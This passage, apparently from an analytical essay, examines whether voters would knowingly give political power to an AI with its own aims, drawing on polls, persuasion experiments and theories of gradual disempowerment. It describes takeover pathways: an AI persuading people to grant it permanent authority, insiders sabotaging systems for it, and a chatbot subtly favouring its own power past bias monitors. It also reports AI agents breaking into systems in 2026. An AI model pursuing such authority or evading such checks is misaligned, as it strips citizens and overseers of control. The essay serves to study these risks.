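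A week before the experiment, participants could also answer an ordinary survey question about AI in government, which would show how many of those who say yes go on to hand over power. Extra groups could start with the AI already in charge and vote on whether to keep it. If 55% of people would give power to a removable AI but 75% would keep one already in charge, the 20-point difference would show the effect of habit.

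In other groups, the AI could start wasting a tenth of the money after the tenth round. The researchers would record how long each group took to remove the AI. To imitate dependency, they could make dividing the money a skill that takes practice, so that groups that had left the task to the AI would be bad at it when they took over.

Playing twenty rounds for a few euros is still very different from living under a government. A city could run a more realistic trial by letting neighbourhoods choose whether an AI should divide a small local budget for a year. But the city would have to keep the power to stop the trial if something went wrong, and residents would probably know that. So researchers can test permanent authority only when the stakes are so low that it hardly matters whether the authority is permanent.

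## Whether an AI could turn grievance into support for its own authority

The last premise of the argument for deliberate support is that people would keep supporting an AI ruler they knew was pursuing its own aims. In a hypothetical case, an AI already governs a country, and its developers announce that it has acquired aims they never gave it and can't remove. Three voters have to decide whether to keep it.

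Elena believes the announcement and votes for the AI anyway. Farid votes for it because he thinks politicians made the announcement up. Grace believes the announcement and would like to vote no, but she votes for the AI because it runs her hospital and pays her pension, and nobody else knows how to do either. Only Elena knowingly supports the AI. Farid is deceived and Grace is dependent, but votes like theirs could keep an AI in power for a long time.

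Elena may still be wrong about the AI's aims. If she thinks it is devoted to science when it is really trying to gather as much computing power as possible, she is partly deceived too.

She could have several reasons for her vote. She may think the AI's aims are harmless, or that it will govern better than politicians in spite of them. Grievance makes the second reason more persuasive, but only under one condition. Let *T* be her rating of life under politicians, 10 her rating of life under an AI that turns out well, and *L* her rating of life under one that turns out badly. On average she gains from choosing the AI if the chance that it turns out well is greater than:

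*(T − L)/(10 − L)*

| | Worst case is 0 | Worst case is −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Contented voter (*T* = 6) | 60% | 87% |
| Aggrieved voter (*T* = 2) | 20% | 73% |

An aggrieved voter needs far less confidence in the AI than a contented one if the worst case is 0, but both need a great deal if it is −20. Grievance therefore matters most among people who think things can't get much worse, which is how Donald Kendal described the young Americans in the Rasmussen poll. Things could get much worse under a permanent ruler with unknown aims, and a knowing supporter has been told about that risk.

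### From resentment to permanent power

The feared path has five steps:

1. Many people resent the politicians who govern them.
2. They already trust an AI as an adviser.
3. The AI, or someone who speaks for it, presents it as standing outside the elite.
4. A crisis makes existing institutions look helpless.
5. Voters or their representatives give the AI power that is hard to take back.

The first step has already happened in many democracies, where trust in parliament has fallen for decades. The third step relies on the idea that a machine can't be corrupted, which many people find plausible. But most forms of resentment don't lead to the fifth step.

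### The wish to see it all burn

Some people who are angry with politicians want better ones, while others want the whole order to fall. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, studied the second group in eight American surveys with almost 11,000 participants. They define the need for chaos as a wish to destroy established structures and start afresh. They measure it by agreement with seven statements, including one about thinking "just let them all burn" when looking at political and social institutions.

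Most people disagreed with most of the statements, and the average score in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. A minority, however, agreed with many of the statements. The researchers later added two statements with the opposite meaning to catch people who agree with everything. The scores were still spread in much the same way.

People who scored higher were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between a person's score and the average, went with about 10 more points of willingness on a 100-point scale. High scorers shared rumours about both parties, including the one they identified with. They were more likely than others to pick a rumour because it could mobilise people against groups they disliked, but no more likely, and if anything less likely, to pick one because they thought it was true.

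The need for chaos was highest among people who take risks to gain status and also feel pushed to the margins of society. It was most closely linked to feeling that one had personally lost status. These are correlations, so they don't show that losing status causes the attitude. PsyPost (2023) reports a later observational study, which concluded that the roles of chaos and party loyalty in spreading such rumours may be more nuanced than earlier work suggested.

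None of the statements mentions AI, but a person with a strong need for chaos could plausibly be a knowing supporter. A warning that an AI might wreck the country's institutions is unlikely to put off someone who wants them wrecked. People who spread rumours without much caring whether they are true may also not care much whether the warning is true.

However, Petersen and his co-authors think these people want disorder because they hope to rise in whatever comes next. An AI that nobody could remove would always rank above them. They might help it into power and then be among the first to turn on it, so they would be poor allies at the fifth step.

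### Asking a chatbot how to vote

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence on the second step, trust in an AI adviser. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. He then explained his views, including that he is to the left of his usual party on immigration.

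Chatbots sometimes go further and name a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from winning one of the top two places in a mayoral primary. Anthropic's chatbot Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than another candidate she was considering. She had set the goal herself, so this was tactical advice that a politically minded friend might give.

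Estimates of how many people ask chatbots for help choosing candidates vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections. Of those users, three quarters wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, asked for suggestions on how to choose.

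Other surveys give higher figures than Pew's for related questions. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in late September about 21% of Americans said they used or planned to use AI to find out about a candidate or ballot issue. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* cites a study by the National Conference on Citizenship, an American civic organisation, which found that 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates, up from 14% two weeks earlier. Interest may have grown as the election approached, but Pew's lower figure suggests that wording and sampling also strongly affect the results.

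People who use chatbots don't necessarily trust them about politics. In the National Conference on Citizenship study, only about 22% had much confidence that AI would give neutral information about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 adults in April, found that 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Mediafax's *Alegătorii din SUA apelează tot mai des la inteligența artificială* reports a survey for a political consultants' foundation in which just 1% said they trusted chatbots' answers to political questions, compared with 27% for national news organisations. By contrast, half or more of Global Dialogues participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, but a person can trust a chatbot with a recipe or a family problem and still be wary of it about politics.

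People who consult chatbots may be right to find them useful. In Britain, about 13% of eligible voters used them for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election, according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the institute's experiments with 2,858 people, researching a topic with a chatbot increased political knowledge about as much as using a search engine.

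*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports another experiment, which tested a chatbot designed as a nonpartisan voter guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot found its information trustworthy and unbiased. They also became more eager to vote and felt more warmly towards supporters of the other party.

These results don't fit well with the fear that an AI would turn grievance into support for its own authority. Johnson used ChatGPT to take his vote more seriously, and people who used the voter guide wanted to vote more. If AI advisers make elections feel more manageable, they may reduce demand for a ruler who would make elections unnecessary. The danger would come from a system that gave reliable advice for years and then began to favour its own authority, because its users would have little reason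 to check its advice.

### How much an AI can change people's minds

The most thorough research relevant to how persuasively an AI could argue for its own authority comes from Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), they had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

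A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted people's views by almost 12 points on average. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model in one comparison, and 52% more persuasive in another. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point, contrary to the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to them. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

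*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants held typed conversations about British policies or a charity, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000 and had helped to choose the issues. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on policy, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

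| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. People also couldn't tell when claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

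The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

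These experiments covered ordinary political questions, and nobody asked participants to give an AI power. An AI making that request would be arguing for itself, and people are usually suspicious when a salesman recommends his own product. Hackenburg and his co-authors note that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive, but such a label doesn't show that the AI has something to gain.

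The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If an AI had an equally persuasive conversation with each of the 8% of American adults who use chatbots for election information, and with nobody else, average agreement among all adults would rise by about one point. Less than a fifth of a point would remain several months later. If it reached the roughly half of adults who use chatbots for any purpose, average agreement would initially rise by more than six points, which could decide a close vote.

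### Changing minds and getting people to act

People who agree with a policy may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI could lead people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

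The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but it gained extra signatures mainly by getting people who already supported it to sign.

This could matter for people like Dan, who would accept rule by AI but are unlikely to do anything to bring it about. An AI that talked to Dan might get him to sign a petition, but that takes a minute and costs nothing. It is unclear whether the same methods would get people to campaign for a new constitution or defend an AI against a court order to remove it.

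Persuasion also tends not to produce the knowing supporters that the fifth premise requires. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If an AI won people over with false claims about itself, its supporters would be deceived, like Farid. To win knowing supporters like Elena, it would have to be open about its aims, which would give people the best reason to refuse.

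An AI could avoid some of this difficulty by admitting that it has aims of its own without saying where they would lead. People who accepted that would know more than Farid, but still not as much as they needed to.

### A public that wants humans in control

American opinion is strongly against an AI with aims of its own. In a poll of adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten, including majorities of Democrats and Republicans, called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

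An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted around the start of March, had similar results. Newsmax reports that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, while 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones.

Young people were particularly negative about AI. Among voters aged 18 to 34 in the NBC poll, negative views of AI exceeded positive ones by 44 percentage points. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of those under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Yet in the Rasmussen poll a year earlier, 41% of likely voters under 40 had supported giving AI control of most policy.

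Careless answers and the wording of the Rasmussen question may explain part of the difference. People can also hold both views. If eight in ten young voters wanted human control of AI, like adults in general, at least 21% of young voters (41 + 80 − 100) would want AI to control policy and humans to control the AI, which is about half of the 41%. These people presumably imagine an AI that follows human instructions, so their support would probably disappear if they learned that it didn't.

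Not all of the roughly one in five people who didn't call human control very important would be open to knowingly supporting rule by AI. Some will have called human control somewhat important, and others may think companies, rather than the government, should control AI.

Resentment of the elite often turns against AI as well. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both criticise the AI industry and have headlined the same event. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports an Economist/YouGov survey in which Americans expected AI to benefit high earners and technology giants and to put low-paid workers at risk. Data centres have become an issue in major midterm races, and an AI that claimed to stand outside the elite would have to explain who owned the ones it ran in.

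The polls do suggest one way an AI could use distrust of politicians to win support for its own authority. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. People want the government to keep AI under control but have little faith in the politicians who would have to do it. Someone might conclude that no human can be trusted to control AI. But a teacher in Utah who complained to the Associated Press that politicians in Washington only help themselves wanted more regulation of AI companies.

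### When a small minority might be enough

A ruler can hold power without being liked by a majority. In a parliament of 100 seats where two large parties hold 48 and 47, a party with the other five can decide which of them governs. It could demand that an AI run a ministry in return for its votes. Its success would depend on how the large parties' voters felt, and for now most of them would object. A small party can win a concession that other voters hardly notice, but this one would be hard to hide.

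Minorities can also matter because of where they work. If one person in a thousand would knowingly help a misaligned AI, a company that let 5,000 employees change its systems would have about five such people. Polls can't measure a group this small, since careless answers can inflate support for almost anything by several percentage points. The company could require three randomly chosen employees to approve each important change. If their views were independent, the chance that all three were supporters would be about one in a billion, but it would be much higher if supporters recruited one another or arranged to work together.

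Insiders like these would be knowing supporters in the full sense, and they could do great damage. But they wouldn't need a resentful public, a trusted adviser or a vote. If they succeeded, they would do so through sabotage, leaving everyone else no choice.

### Opinion in a crisis

Polls taken in ordinary times may be a poor guide to what people would accept in an emergency, but the evidence is thin. After the attacks of September 2001, Americans rallied to the leaders they already had, and a minister's warning had no significant effect on how Germans judged the use of AI to choose sites for wind turbines.

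The summer of 2026 was a small test of how the public responds to a crisis caused by AI. AI agents from major companies broke into the systems of private firms, research institutions and government agencies. In February, before these incidents, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC found that 64% did. The questions weren't identical, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, so opinion could have shifted somewhat without the polls showing it. But there is no sign of a large change, and certainly none in AI's favour.

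A different kind of crisis, such as a banking collapse that politicians had caused and an AI had predicted, might have a different effect. It would also make it less reassuring that persuasion fades. If an AI won people over in a ten-minute conversation and they voted the same week, much of the effect would remain when they voted, and any permanent power they gave the AI would continue after the effect had faded.

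Constitutions often require a second vote after an election, or a majority larger than half, before they can be amended, because people in a crisis make decisions they later regret. An AI that sought permanent power legally would therefore have to keep its supporters for months or years, and the persuasion experiments found AI weakest at keeping people persuaded over time. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and his co-authors leave that question to future research.

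### Leaders who borrow an AI's appeal

A human politician seems more likely than an AI to exploit the idea of an impartial machine. Edi Rama did so in Albania when he made an AI, Diella, a minister but left the decisions to humans. A less scrupulous leader could have an AI announce unpopular decisions that he had made himself. Voters who trusted the AI would be supporting him without realising it.

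Persuasive AI could strengthen such leaders in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that rich campaigns and governments may get the best systems first. Even if everyone had equal access, AI companies could decide which positions their systems will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so it wouldn't necessarily concentrate power.

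In these cases the aims belong to people, and the AI isn't misaligned if it does what they intend. But the two dangers can combine. A leader who relies on an AI to stay in power has good reason to give it more access and to silence engineers who say it is behaving oddly. If the AI then turned out to have aims of its own, he would have given it authority that voters meant for him. Neither he nor his voters would have knowingly supported a misaligned AI, so the fifth premise would still be false.

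### Whether an AI has sought political backing

An AI system would count as seeking political backing if it tried, without being told to, to win people's support for giving it more authority. Albania's AI minister and AI candidates such as VIC don't qualify, because people put them into politics. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold conversations with voters, but people choose the goal in those cases too.

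The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued an aim that nobody had given them, but the aim was technical and required no public support. The incident shows that AI systems can act together on unintended aims, which makes it harder to rule out a political aim in future.

An attempt by an AI system to do this would be difficult to detect. If a chatbot slightly favoured its own authority in private conversations with millions of people, journalists would have no public speech to report. The company that runs the chatbot could search its records or ask the chatbot the same political questions thousands of times. OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias, according to NPR. But a check for bias between parties might miss a bias towards AI, since neither party holds that position.

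### Losing control without any supporters

An AI could also gain authority without anyone's support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose control of society as AI slowly reduces their influence over institutions such as the economy and the state. Companies and governments would keep replacing people wherever AI was cheaper or better. This could happen without a sudden leap in what AI can do, and without a hostile AI.

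People have influence over a government partly because it needs workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it, and any of them can refuse. If AI did all this work, the government could safely ignore people even if they could still vote. Nick Land's question of how to stop a ruler from devouring society would then apply to a whole system of institutions, with no particular ruler to blame.

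As in the "failure by success" that Wuttke and colleagues describe, AI could come to rule without anyone wanting it to, and a contented public might resist less than an angry one. Resentment could slow this shift if it led people to resist automation while governments still needed their cooperation.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and co-authors and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. Polls give some reason to doubt that assumption, since most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Progress also sometimes stalls, as when OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. But a company can reverse such a decision at any time, and laws take longer to pass. Pointer reported in October that members of both parties had proposed ways to regulate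 AI, but that none of the proposals was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess for the midterms.
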